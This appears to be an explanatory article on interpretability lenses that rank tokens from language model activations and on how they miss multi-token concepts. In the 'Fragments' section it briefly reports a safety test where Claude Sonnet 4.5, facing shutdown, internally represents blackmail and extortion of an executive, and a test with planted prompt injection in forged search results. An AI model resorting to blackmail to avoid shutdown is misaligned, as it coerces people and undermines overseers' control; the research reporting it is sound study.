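# Whether single-token readouts of language models miss multi-token and non-verbal content

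## How activations are translated into tokens

A vocabulary readout, or lens, turns an activation, one of the lists of numbers a language model computes between input and output, into a ranking of tokens, the words and word parts in which the model writes. Researchers use these rankings to look for things a model represents without writing them down, such as the intermediate result of a sum or the recognition that a search result is forged. The main readouts are the logit lens (2020), the tuned lens (2023) and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens (2026). Each entry in their rankings is a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write, like "prompt injection", has no entry of its own, and neither does content that no word names.

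### From text to vectors and back

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, while rare words are split into pieces. The vocabulary also includes single characters and symbols. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and "autoregressive" is not among them. In an example from the blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), the word is split into "aut" and "oregressive", which don't match its meaningful parts. The models examined in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) have vocabularies of about 50,000 to more than 250,000 tokens, but even the largest leaves out nearly all names and phrases.

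The model looks up a vector for each token (1,600 numbers long in the largest version of GPT-2) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer ℓ computes an update F and adds it to the vector h that it received:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Attention provides part of the update by bringing in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward block provides the rest by transforming the vector at each position separately. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared memory that the blocks update in turn. An activation is the value of this stream at one layer and one token position.

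The model rescales the final layer's activation (written as "norm" in formulas) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. Each token's score is the inner product of its row with the rescaled activation, so the score is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, which the model uses to choose the next token.

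Models seem to represent concepts in their middle layers in roughly the same way as they represent tokens in the final layer. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, gives an engineering reason to expect this. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts about him at the token "Jordan", including that he played basketball, before the text has called for his sport. Many different later computations might need that fact. A fixed direction for basketball that any of them can read is efficient for the same reason that a stable interface is efficient in software. A model can fit in far more of these directions than an activation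 has numbers, provided they are nearly perpendicular to one another, an arrangement known as superposition.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for these directions without using the vocabulary. An SAE is a separate, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, whose entries are called SAE features. A feature can stand for anything that recurs in the activations, such as a word, a phrase or the length of a line. Unlike a lens's directions, which each come with a token attached, features have no labels, so a person or another model has to work out what each one means from the texts on which it is most active. Training the dictionary also takes a lot of compute.

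### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's last step early. It takes an activation h_ℓ from some middle layer ℓ and treats it as though it were the final one:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Because the layers only add to the stream, the result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the top entries usually moved from nonsense in the earliest layers to words of roughly the right kind, and then to good guesses. After "aut", for instance, one early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with "oregressive". This isn't guaranteed to work, because a model could rotate the whole space at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist also warned that activations probably hold other information that no ranking of tokens would reveal.

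Several later models turned out to be less readable. Belrose and colleagues could get little out of GPT-Neo and BLOOM with the logit lens, and in more than half the layers of BLOOM the top entry was often just the token that the model had last received. They traced part of the trouble to drift: the same feature can point in different directions at different depths. Their tuned lens puts a correction in front of the unembedding:

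softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Here A_ℓ is a square matrix and b_ℓ a constant vector. Training adjusts both separately for each layer to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output probabilities. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens.

This method can miss intermediate steps because the map is trained only to match the model's final output. A map that goes straight to the answer therefore scores best.

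### The J-lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the trained map with a measured one. Their work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The measurement is of what happens to the model's final activations when something nudges an earlier activation very slightly. For small nudges a matrix, the Jacobian, describes the effect. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final activation at position t′ per unit of change in the j-th number of the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The J-lens uses an average of these matrices:

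J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t) over t, t′ ≥ t, and prompts

So the average runs over starting positions, over the same and all later positions in the text, and over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. The readout is then

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts removes the effects of how a concept is used in one particular text and keeps the model's general tendency to produce the associated token. Later positions matter because that token may not come next. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Michael Jordan" but likely to appear further on, so a lens that looked only at the next word would tend to miss it. Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens to including later positions, at least on the quantitative tests.

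Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each number in the activation. Researchers need to fit it only once per model, and Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for it to beat the two older lenses. Nanda's group used four prompts to fit a J-lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight H200 processors.

Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ gives a matrix with one row per token. Each row is a token vector, the direction at layer ℓ that the lens assigns to that token. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its token vector with the activation. The lens is therefore restricted to one direction per token in the vocabulary, and anything the model stores along another direction can affect the ranking only through its overlap with these.

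Why an average of tiny nudges should reveal concepts at all is less settled, and two of the explanations on offer look incompatible at first. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the rest of the model as a function f that maps an activation h to the average final activation from that position onward. They show that if the activations at a layer followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear fit to f:

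E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

On this account, the J-lens approximates a regression. Nanda argues that it works better than the tuned lens because it differs from a regression. A regression picks up everything that tends to follow from a concept downstream, but the J-lens uses an infinitesimal nudge, which is too small to trigger that further processing, so it reflects only what the activation already contains.

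Both accounts can be right. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the average Jacobian differs from the regression slope, and Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the difference. The tuned lens also fits a different target, the next-token prediction at the current position. On Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, the error of the linear approximation was largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output, which may be why J-lens readouts from early layers are mostly noise.

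Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect in the average. These are pairs that lie close together in the text and pairs that involve a few especially influential positions. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, their measure of how widely intermediate concepts appeared in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1, averaged over six tasks. The standard way of building the lens can evidently be improved, even for concepts that are tokens.

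### An example: the colour of the fourth planet

To name the colour of the fourth planet from the sun, a model has to get from that description to Mars, an intermediate concept whose name appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "red". Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a prompt of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. They numbered its layers from 0 to 100 by depth.

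With the J-lens, the top token is "color" at first, then "Mars" in higher layers, then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" further down the list at some layers. The tuned lens alone would suggest that the model had its answer a third of the way through and did little afterwards.

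Layer 38 is also about where J-lens readouts begin to make sense in Sonnet 4.5, and they continue to show concepts of this sort until about layer 92. Gurnee and colleagues call this band of layers the workspace, after a theory in neuroscience. The scores don't clearly single out any tokens in earlier layers, and the list becomes a prediction of the next token in later ones. The boundaries are based mainly on statistics of the lens's own output, so the early layers may only seem empty because of a fault in the lens, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. In the model that Nanda's group examined, the workspace seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands rather than one.

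That "Mars" appears in a list does not show that the model uses it. The test for that is a swap, which exchanges one concept for another inside the activation and checks whether the answer changes to match. Suppose v_s is the token vector of the concept present and v_t that of its replacement. The procedure places the two side by side in a matrix V and computes how much of each the activation contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. It then exchanges the two amounts, an operation σ, and writes the result back:

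h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The swap leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", but after "spider" is replaced with "ant" in the activation, it answers "6". Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the answer matching the swapped-in concept rose to first place in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

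Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the vector for "spider" changes the answer directly, because the vector has some "8" mixed into it, by also swapping the answers themselves at various depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, by a median of about 17 percent, which is hard to explain if the concept swap works by changing an "8" in the vector.

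The token vectors can also divide an activation into a part that the lens can express and a part that it cannot. There are many more token vectors than an activation has numbers, so without a limit on how many are used, some combination of them can reproduce practically any activation, and the division would be meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a sum of k token vectors with non-negative weights. They usually keep k to 25 or less, since about 25 token vectors are active above chance level at a typical position in the workspace layers. For each activation, an algorithm called gradient pursuit picks the token vectors and weights that come closest to it. Their sum is the J-space component, and the remainder, which makes up most of the activation, lies outside the J-space.

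### How well the lenses recover known concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each built around known intermediate concepts. The sets covered two-step factual questions, loose associations, questions in other languages, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. A lens succeeded on a prompt if it ranked the concept in its top k at any layer, and the overall score combined results for many values of k. The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on factual questions and associations and larger on the rest. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes. Swaps along J-lens directions also changed the model's answer more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions, so the J-lens is also better at finding directions the model uses in its computation.

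All the intermediate concepts in this test were single-token words. That is a reasonable way to compare three methods that share a vocabulary, but the scores only measure how often a lens finds a concept it can name. They don't estimate how often a model's intermediate concepts can be named with a single token.

Results from other models are mixed. Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind whom Anthropic had asked to review the work, fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior colleagues, using 25 prompts. Nanda reports that the core claims held up. Tests with other languages and with misspellings succeeded. Swaps also worked on questions that asked the model to name an item it had chosen, but the effect was weak. Tests with rhymes and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. On the two-step factual questions, swapping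 the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, possibly because the questions were too easy. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, shows the spider question on a Qwen model with "spiders" as the top entry, and offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models.

An independent replication on GPT-2 failed. It compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction, and the logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small version and 22 of 23 in the medium one. More fitting data did not help. The J-lens is also the worst of the three lenses at next-token prediction on Sonnet 4.5, so this result is less damaging than it seems. The bigger problem is that the J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, where averaging over later positions should help. The replication did not test intermediate concepts,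 and the logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the J-lens is the better tool on every model, especially a small one.

The J-lens has its clearest successes with words like "Mars" and "spider", which have tokens of their own. "Blackmail" and "prompt injection" have no single token in Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary, which leaves open what the J-lens's list of tokens shows for such concepts.

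## Whether models hold multi-token words and names as single units

A lens's list of tokens can miss the concept "blackmail" only if the model represents that concept as a single unit. The model might instead leave the word's fragments at their original token positions and use them separately. In that case, no single activation would contain "blackmail", so there would be no such concept for a lens to miss when it reads one activation at a time. If the model merges the fragments into one vector for the whole word, the lens does miss the concept, because it has no direction for that vector.

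Most dictionary words are split into several tokens. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) found that, for most models, single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in the Open Multilingual WordNet, a database that links words with the same meaning across languages. English words are split the least. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3's tokenizer needs more than four times as many tokens for Hindi as for the same text in English, and about ten times as many for Odia.

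Researchers have used decoding and causal experiments to test for whole-word vectors. Decoding experiments try to recover the word from an activation, but they can succeed even if the model never uses the information or if the decoder combines the tokens itself. Causal experiments intervene on the supposed whole-word vector, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant". Most work before 2025 relied on decoding.

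### Recovering a word from one activation

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, to test how much of the coming text a single activation contains. For example, the model should continue "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the activation at "in" into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model still produced "New", "York" and "City". The method worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained for the purpose. It then predicted the token after the next one correctly about 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a table of which tokens usually follow which.

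An activation therefore contains more than the next token, but this is weak evidence that the model holds multi-token words and names as single units. If the model stored names as wholes, the method should have done better on names than on other text, but it did the same or slightly worse (44% for the token after the next one). Accuracy depended much more on how predictable the text was, rising from 26% where the model gave its next token a probability below 30% to 95% where that probability was above 90%.

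Later work looked at words the model has just read, and mostly at their last token. A language model processes text from left to right, so it cannot connect "Space" with Seattle until it reaches "Needle". Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied this position in Meta's open models Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes (classifiers that apply a single matrix to an activation) to identify the current token or one of its neighbours. At the last token of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the early layers, but it did not fall this way at other positions. The same drop appeared at the last token of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles, such as "northeastern", which Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".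 The researchers called this effect token erasure and interpreted it as a sign that the model replaces the fragments with a representation of the whole.

They then used the effect to extract an implicit vocabulary, meaning the set of token sequences that the model treats as words. Take a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q. Let δ(t, i) be the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token at position t + i. The erasure score is

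ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ_t Σ_i s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

where t runs from p to q and i takes the values −2 and −1. The sign s is +1 if the token at t + i lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies outside. A sequence scores highly when information about its own tokens fades and information about the tokens before it does not. An algorithm scores every sequence in a document and keeps the best ones that don't overlap.

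The resulting sequences made a poor vocabulary. Five hundred Wikipedia articles yielded about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 45% were multi-token words or names. These covered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of about 900 sequences were words or names, though the list included some longer expressions such as "gold medalists". On a different set of texts, one of the ten highest-scoring sequences for Llama-2-7b was a row of 72 equals signs. The results also can't be checked against a list of the model's real units, because no such list exists. A failing probe shows only that the old information has become hard to read with a single matrix, not what replaced it.

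Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for direct evidence that a model replaces a word's separate tokens with a single unit. They took 10,000 multi-token English words and shuffled the pieces to make nonsense words, keeping endings like "ing" at the end. A simple classifier using the last token's activation in layer 13 of Llama2-7B distinguished real words from nonsense with 89% accuracy. Accuracy was only 61% using the second-to-last token, so the signal depends on the word being complete.

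Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model could recover a word from the activation of its last token. They put this activation in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the original word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with activations from every layer. They concluded that the model has an inner lexicon that is much larger than its token vocabulary but does not cover every word.

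Later work by Mehta and colleagues complicates the idea of a lexicon. They applied the same technique to parts of words, mainly in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". They could already recover "Lay" at the second fragment in the first layer, and the full name at the last fragment in the fifth layer. They saw this gradual merging in several languages, including Gujarati. "Lay" has nothing to do with the meaning of "Layla", so a string that can be recovered whole from an activation need not be a concept.

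Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, built the Entity Lens, which writes out a whole name from one activation. For each layer, they trained a single vector that prompts the model to produce the name belonging to the activation placed before it. They tested Pythia and Phi models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the best exactly reproduced up to 65% of the names in a set of news texts. About 13% of these names were single tokens, which makes the test somewhat easier. As a control, which the earlier studies lacked, they trained the same kind of vector to recover arbitrary three-token sequences, and it succeeded only 9% of the time. So names do have a special status in the model, and recovering them takes more than reading back recent tokens. A name's frequency in a large collection of training text affected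 recovery more than its number of tokens.

However, when the lens could also use the surrounding text, the score rose from about 64% to 93%. Morand and colleagues concluded that the last token's activation does not generally store the full name, although earlier work had assumed it did. Part of the spelling can remain in the activations of earlier tokens, and the model can retrieve it through attention. Averaging the activations of all the name's tokens made the spelling easier to recover but facts, such as a landmark's country, harder to recover, so spelling and meaning seem to be partly separate. When the lens got a name wrong, it usually produced one with a related meaning, so the rate of exact reproduction probably understates how often the last token holds the concept.

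### Interventions on whole words

These results don't show that the model uses the merged vector. Kaplan and colleagues ran an early causal test of this, using single-token words they had split by hand, such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing". They removed the feed-forward updates that pointed to the whole word, which affected about 5% of layers. Recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates changed little. They also split country names and asked the model for the capitals. Accuracy was 88% with the split names, 74% after random removals, and 41% after removing the updates for the country's name, which indicates that the model used the assembled name to answer.

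Kaplan and colleagues described the merging of a word's tokens as retrieving the word from a store in the feed-forward blocks. Busigin and Pinter (2026) dispute that account in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Llama 2-7B merges "po" and "or" into "poor" successfully but does badly with "err" and "or". Across thousands of such pairs, copying the output of the second layer's attention from the successful run into the failed one moved the late-layer activation 53% of the way to the successful word. Doing the same with ordinary word pairs, such as "the cat" and "a cat", had about an eighth of the effect.

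Attention brings a small signal from the first fragment, and the feed-forward block combines it with the second. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the feed-forward output up from zero to its normal strength, the activation moved smoothly towards the activation for the whole word. If the block were retrieving a stored entry, the activation should have jumped at some threshold. They found the same two stages in all twelve models tested. Merging took one to five layers in models whose attention uses the relative positions of tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each absolute position.

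Merging can also fail, which makes the model's output worse. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2-7B continues with words like "technology", but when it is split into "advance" and "d", the model continues as though "d" were the start of a new word. The model's top prediction matched its prediction for the unsplit word 78% of the time in the best-merged fifth of words and 24% of the time in the worst-merged fifth.

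These ablations and patches only test words that have their own token, because they need that token as a reference. Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the mechanism is the same for words that never had one, which is the case that matters for lenses.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, tested names that take several tokens. Attention consists of many heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own way. Researchers already knew that some of these heads, called induction heads, help a model repeat earlier text by copying the next token. Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy a whole word at once in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

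Feucht and colleagues built prompts from a string of random tokens, a name or word, and then the same random string again. "Waxwing", for example, is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". In a second version of each prompt, they replaced everything in the first half, so the model had nothing to copy. They then took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the position just before "w", and inserted it into the altered one. A head that copies only the next token would help the model produce "w", so they measured how much the insertion raised the probability of "ax", one step later. Averaged over 1,024 names, some heads raised it clearly. With random tokens in place of a name, the largest effect was at most a third as big. The heads that scored highest also tended to attend to the end of the word they were about to copy, where the merged representation should be.

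Feucht and colleagues call these concept induction heads. Disabling them in Llama-2-7b made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy text exactly. Disabling the token-copying heads had the opposite effect. The model could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. With its token-copying heads disabled, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation between the two kinds of heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

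In another experiment, they took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. An Italian word and its Chinese equivalent consist of different tokens, so the heads cannot have been passing along a series of word fragments. This is the best evidence that models move meanings as units. However, the vocabulary included common words like "child", so the experiment didn't test only multi-token words.

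The weights of these heads also show roughly which part of an activation holds the meaning. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) added up the matrices through which the 80 heads read and write, and applied the sum to the last token's activation in Llama-2-7b. They tried arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give Beijing. The result was closest to the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% on unprocessed activations. Keeping only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy. A different map, built from the token-copying heads, worked for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. This is also decoding evidence, but it fits the split between spelling and meaning in the Entity Lens results.

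Some names appear to have their own neuron. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched Qwen2.5-7B for feed-forward neurons that respond strongly to one person or place, whatever the prompt asks about it. Across 200 well-known names, nearly all the top candidates were in the first six layers. Reversing the sign of the Barack Obama neuron and tripling its strength cut a normalised score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump was still 0.996. Suppressing a name's neuron had a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 names.

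Activating a neuron could also supply a missing name. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position the average activation for all names, and turned on the neurons for one name, usually just one neuron. On questions the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they turned on a neuron for a different name. Misspellings and translations of a name mostly led to the same neuron, as expected if it represents the person rather than the string. But Yona and colleagues chose the strength of the intervention separately for each name, which probably inflates the result, and the causal evidence was weaker in the six other models they examined.

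### One direction or an ordered set

Valois and colleagues propose a different picture, in which a word is not one direction at all. Under their Frame Representation Hypothesis, a word of t tokens is a matrix made from the tokens' rows in W_U, kept in order:

W = (u(w₁), u(w₂), …, u(w_t))

Mathematicians call an ordered set of vectors a frame if the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Order matters because the same tokens can spell different words. In Gemma 2, "ad" and "mit" make "admit", while "mit" and "ad" make "mitad", the Spanish for "half". Adding or averaging the two tokens' vectors would give the same result for both words.

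The similarity between two words A and B, with k₁ and k₂ tokens, compares them position by position:

ρ(A, B) = Σ_j a_jᵀ M b_j / √(k₁k₂)

where M is the inverse covariance matrix of the rows of W_U, and j runs up to the length of the shorter word. A concept is the frame closest on average to all the words that express it. "Vegetarian", for instance, comes from words such as "meatless" and "herbivore". To look for a concept of k tokens in a text, Valois and colleagues compare its frame with the activations at the last k positions.

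*The Frame Representation Hypothesis* provides weaker evidence than it appears to about how models store multi-token words. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi 3, more than 99% of words have linearly independent token vectors. But almost any handful of different vectors is independent in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this would be true however the model stores words. Words also match the frames of their own concepts better than random frames do, which is unsurprising because each concept frame is an average of those same words. The method can also steer text by picking, from the model's most likely next tokens, the one that best fits a chosen concept. This doesn't test how the model stores a word internally, because it selects among outputs without changing the activations. The journal version extends the demonstrations to a fourth model family, Qwen-2-VL.

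How to interpret a lens's token list depends on how the model represents a multi-token word. If the word is an ordered set of token vectors, the fragments in the list are its components, and a reader could in principle reassemble them. If the word is a single direction, the list shows only how much that direction overlaps with the directions of individual tokens.

The evidence so far favours the view that a single vector holds the meaning of a multi-token word or name. The concept heads carried a word into a language where its tokens were completely different, and a single neuron at one position could stand in for a name. Spelling seems to be spread, in order, over several positions. The Entity Lens did much better when it had access to the earlier tokens, and when it used an average of the token embeddings, which discards their order, it turned "ITALY" into "YALIT".

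A direct test would ask a model about the meaning of words that have no token of their own, while replacing their activations with those of another word. If replacing only the last token's activation changed the answer as much as replacing the activations at all of the word's positions, the meaning would be in one vector. If the answer changed only when the activations at every position were replaced, in the right order, that would support frames. The test should include ordinary phrases, because the causal experiments so far used names and dictionary words. A phrase like "prompt injection", whose parts keep much of their own meaning, may not become a unit in the same way.

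## What a token list shows when the concept is not a token

When a model has merged "black" and "mail" into one vector for "blackmail", a lens can show only the tokens that overlap with that vector. Sometimes a few tokens overlap strongly, and these tend to be pieces of the concept's name. In other cases many tokens overlap weakly and none stands out. Even if every part of an idea reaches the top of the list, the list doesn't show how the parts combine.

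### Fragments

In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as a company's email assistant and finds out that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that at one point while the model reads the emails, the top J-lens entries are "black" and "ext". These are presumably the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". On a question that requires the model to think of photosynthesis, the closest entry is "phot". In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 received forged search results, and the list at that point contained "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". The model had apparently recognised a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text planted in the material it reads. But "prompt" and "injection" are separate entries with another word between them, so a person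 has to combine them.

A fragment can be part of many names. "Phot" also begins "photon", and "black" is a word by itself. A reader who already suspects blackmail will read the entry "black" as part of that word, while one who doesn't may read it as a colour.

The rest of a name shows up much less often than its beginning. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) assembled 2,400 sentences for a model to complete, each of which depends on a concept of two to four tokens that the sentence describes but doesn't name. One sentence asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, so the model has to think of a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". They tested five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, here using the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens that works better on early layers. The concept ranked in the top ten for 40% to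 64% of the sentences, depending on the model, when they searched with only its first token's vector, and for 17% to 22% when they used the average of the remaining tokens' vectors. They included only sentences for which the model had named the concept among its own suggestions, so both figures are probably higher than they would be on all 2,400.

This difference makes sense because the lens is built on what the model tends to write, and the model can write "hole" for this concept only after writing "black".

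Even the concept's first token is often missing from the list. Gong and colleagues rephrased 1,518 of their sentences as direct questions and applied the J-lens. The first token reached the top ten for 72% of the questions on Gemma-3-12B, 42% on Llama-3.1-8B and 3% on Qwen3-14B. Putting the description before the question raised the figure for Qwen3-14B to 19%. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently work out the concept with these wordings. A missing first token therefore doesn't show whether the lens missed the concept or the model never worked it out.

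When Gong and colleagues gave a model the correct first token together with the original sentence, it completed the concept's name correctly 89.9% of the time. Fragments are therefore useful clues, but the sentence already describes the concept, so much of the answer may come from the sentence rather than the activation. An investigator who completes a fragment from context also risks reporting a concept inferred from the text instead of one the model represents.

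### Why adding up the fragments does not help

Adding or averaging the token vectors of a name gives a single vector for the whole name, but loses the order of the tokens. "Black hole" and "hole black" therefore get the same vector, as do "admit" and "mitad".

The sum also contains no information that was missing from the list. For an activation h,

⟨v_black + v_hole, h⟩ = ⟨v_black, h⟩ + ⟨v_hole, h⟩

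The score for "black hole" is the sum of the lens's scores for "black" and "hole". If the model stores the astronomical object partly along another direction, the sum also misses that part. A sentence about a black car stuck in a hole could easily score higher than one about collapsing stars.

Gong and colleagues tested vectors built from pieces of a word, using 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models. They split each word in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". Since the whole word has its own J-lens vector, they could check whether the constructed vector was closer to that one than to the vectors of the other 499 words. The average of the two pieces matched the right word 67% of the time on the best model and 23% on the worst. The first piece alone did about as well, at 29% to 58%, and it beat the average on Gemma-3-12B.

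They also collected 37 pairs of concepts that start with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". Each concept came with its own sentence, and a method succeeded on a pair if it scored the correct concept higher for both sentences. The first token's vector can never succeed because both concepts share it. Averaging all the tokens' vectors succeeded on 18 pairs with Llama-3.1-8B but on only 7 with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B. That is barely better than a control with vectors assigned to the wrong concepts, which succeeded on 4 to 6. Vectors that Gong and colleagues derived from the whole phrase succeeded on 19 to 26 pairs, so the activations contained information that distinguished the concepts.

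It would be more principled to compute a phrase's vector in the same way as a token's, from the effect of a small nudge to an activation. That requires the gradient of the phrase's probability, which is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. This probability has several factors:

P("black hole" | h) = P("black" | h) × P("hole" | h, "black")

The model computes the first factor in a single run. It can compute the second only once "black" is in the text, so the researcher has to sample or insert that token and run the model again. Each phrase needs its own runs, whereas one set of backward passes covers every token in the vocabulary. The second factor may also carry little information. Once most of a name is in the text, the last fragment is nearly certain whatever the activation contains, so nudging the activation hardly changes the fragment's probability.

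### Success by concept length

To test how the number of tokens in a concept's name affects the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues wrote 126 questions that require an intermediate concept with a name one to four tokens long. They then checked whether the lens placed the concept in its top ten. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts, but its success fell sharply as the names got longer. As the arithmetic above suggests, averaging the scores of a name's tokens did not help.

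Swaps along J-lens vectors showed the same trend. Of 112 pairs of concepts, 53 had single-token names and 59 had longer ones, and the swaps changed the answer much less often for the longer names. For example, the model answers "Russian" when asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven inside the activation should change the answer to "German", but swapping the vector for "tch" with the vector for "beeth" does not change it.

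The drop is unlikely to come from longer names belonging to more obscure things that the model is worse at working out. The Template Lens, which has one direction for each whole word, did about equally well at every length on the same questions. The longer concepts were therefore in the activations, but the J-lens missed them. This is the best evidence that restricting the J-lens to single tokens makes it lose information. However, the test is small, averaging about 32 questions per length, and it doesn't measure how often models use multi-token concepts in ordinary text.

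Gong and colleagues found that, on their five models, the J-lens continued to show the first token of a concept's name whether the name had two, three or four tokens. This does not contradict the earlier result, because they counted the first token alone as a success. A readout of "black" would count as finding "black hole" even if nothing else in the readout indicated a black hole.

### Smearing

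A small example shows how much a list can leave out. Suppose activations have only four dimensions, and the token vectors for "black", "hole" and "coffee" lie along the first three. The model stores the concept of a black hole as the vector

c = (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0.81)

which has length 1 after rounding. The lens gives "black" a score of 0.5, "hole" 0.3 and "coffee" 0, which looks like a perfectly good readout. But the squares of these scores add up to only 0.34. The remaining 66% or so of the vector's squared length lies along the fourth dimension, which has no token. Another concept, stored as (0.5, 0.3, 0, −0.81), would produce exactly the same list, although its cosine with c is −0.32. Cosine measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite, so these two concepts point more away from each other than together.

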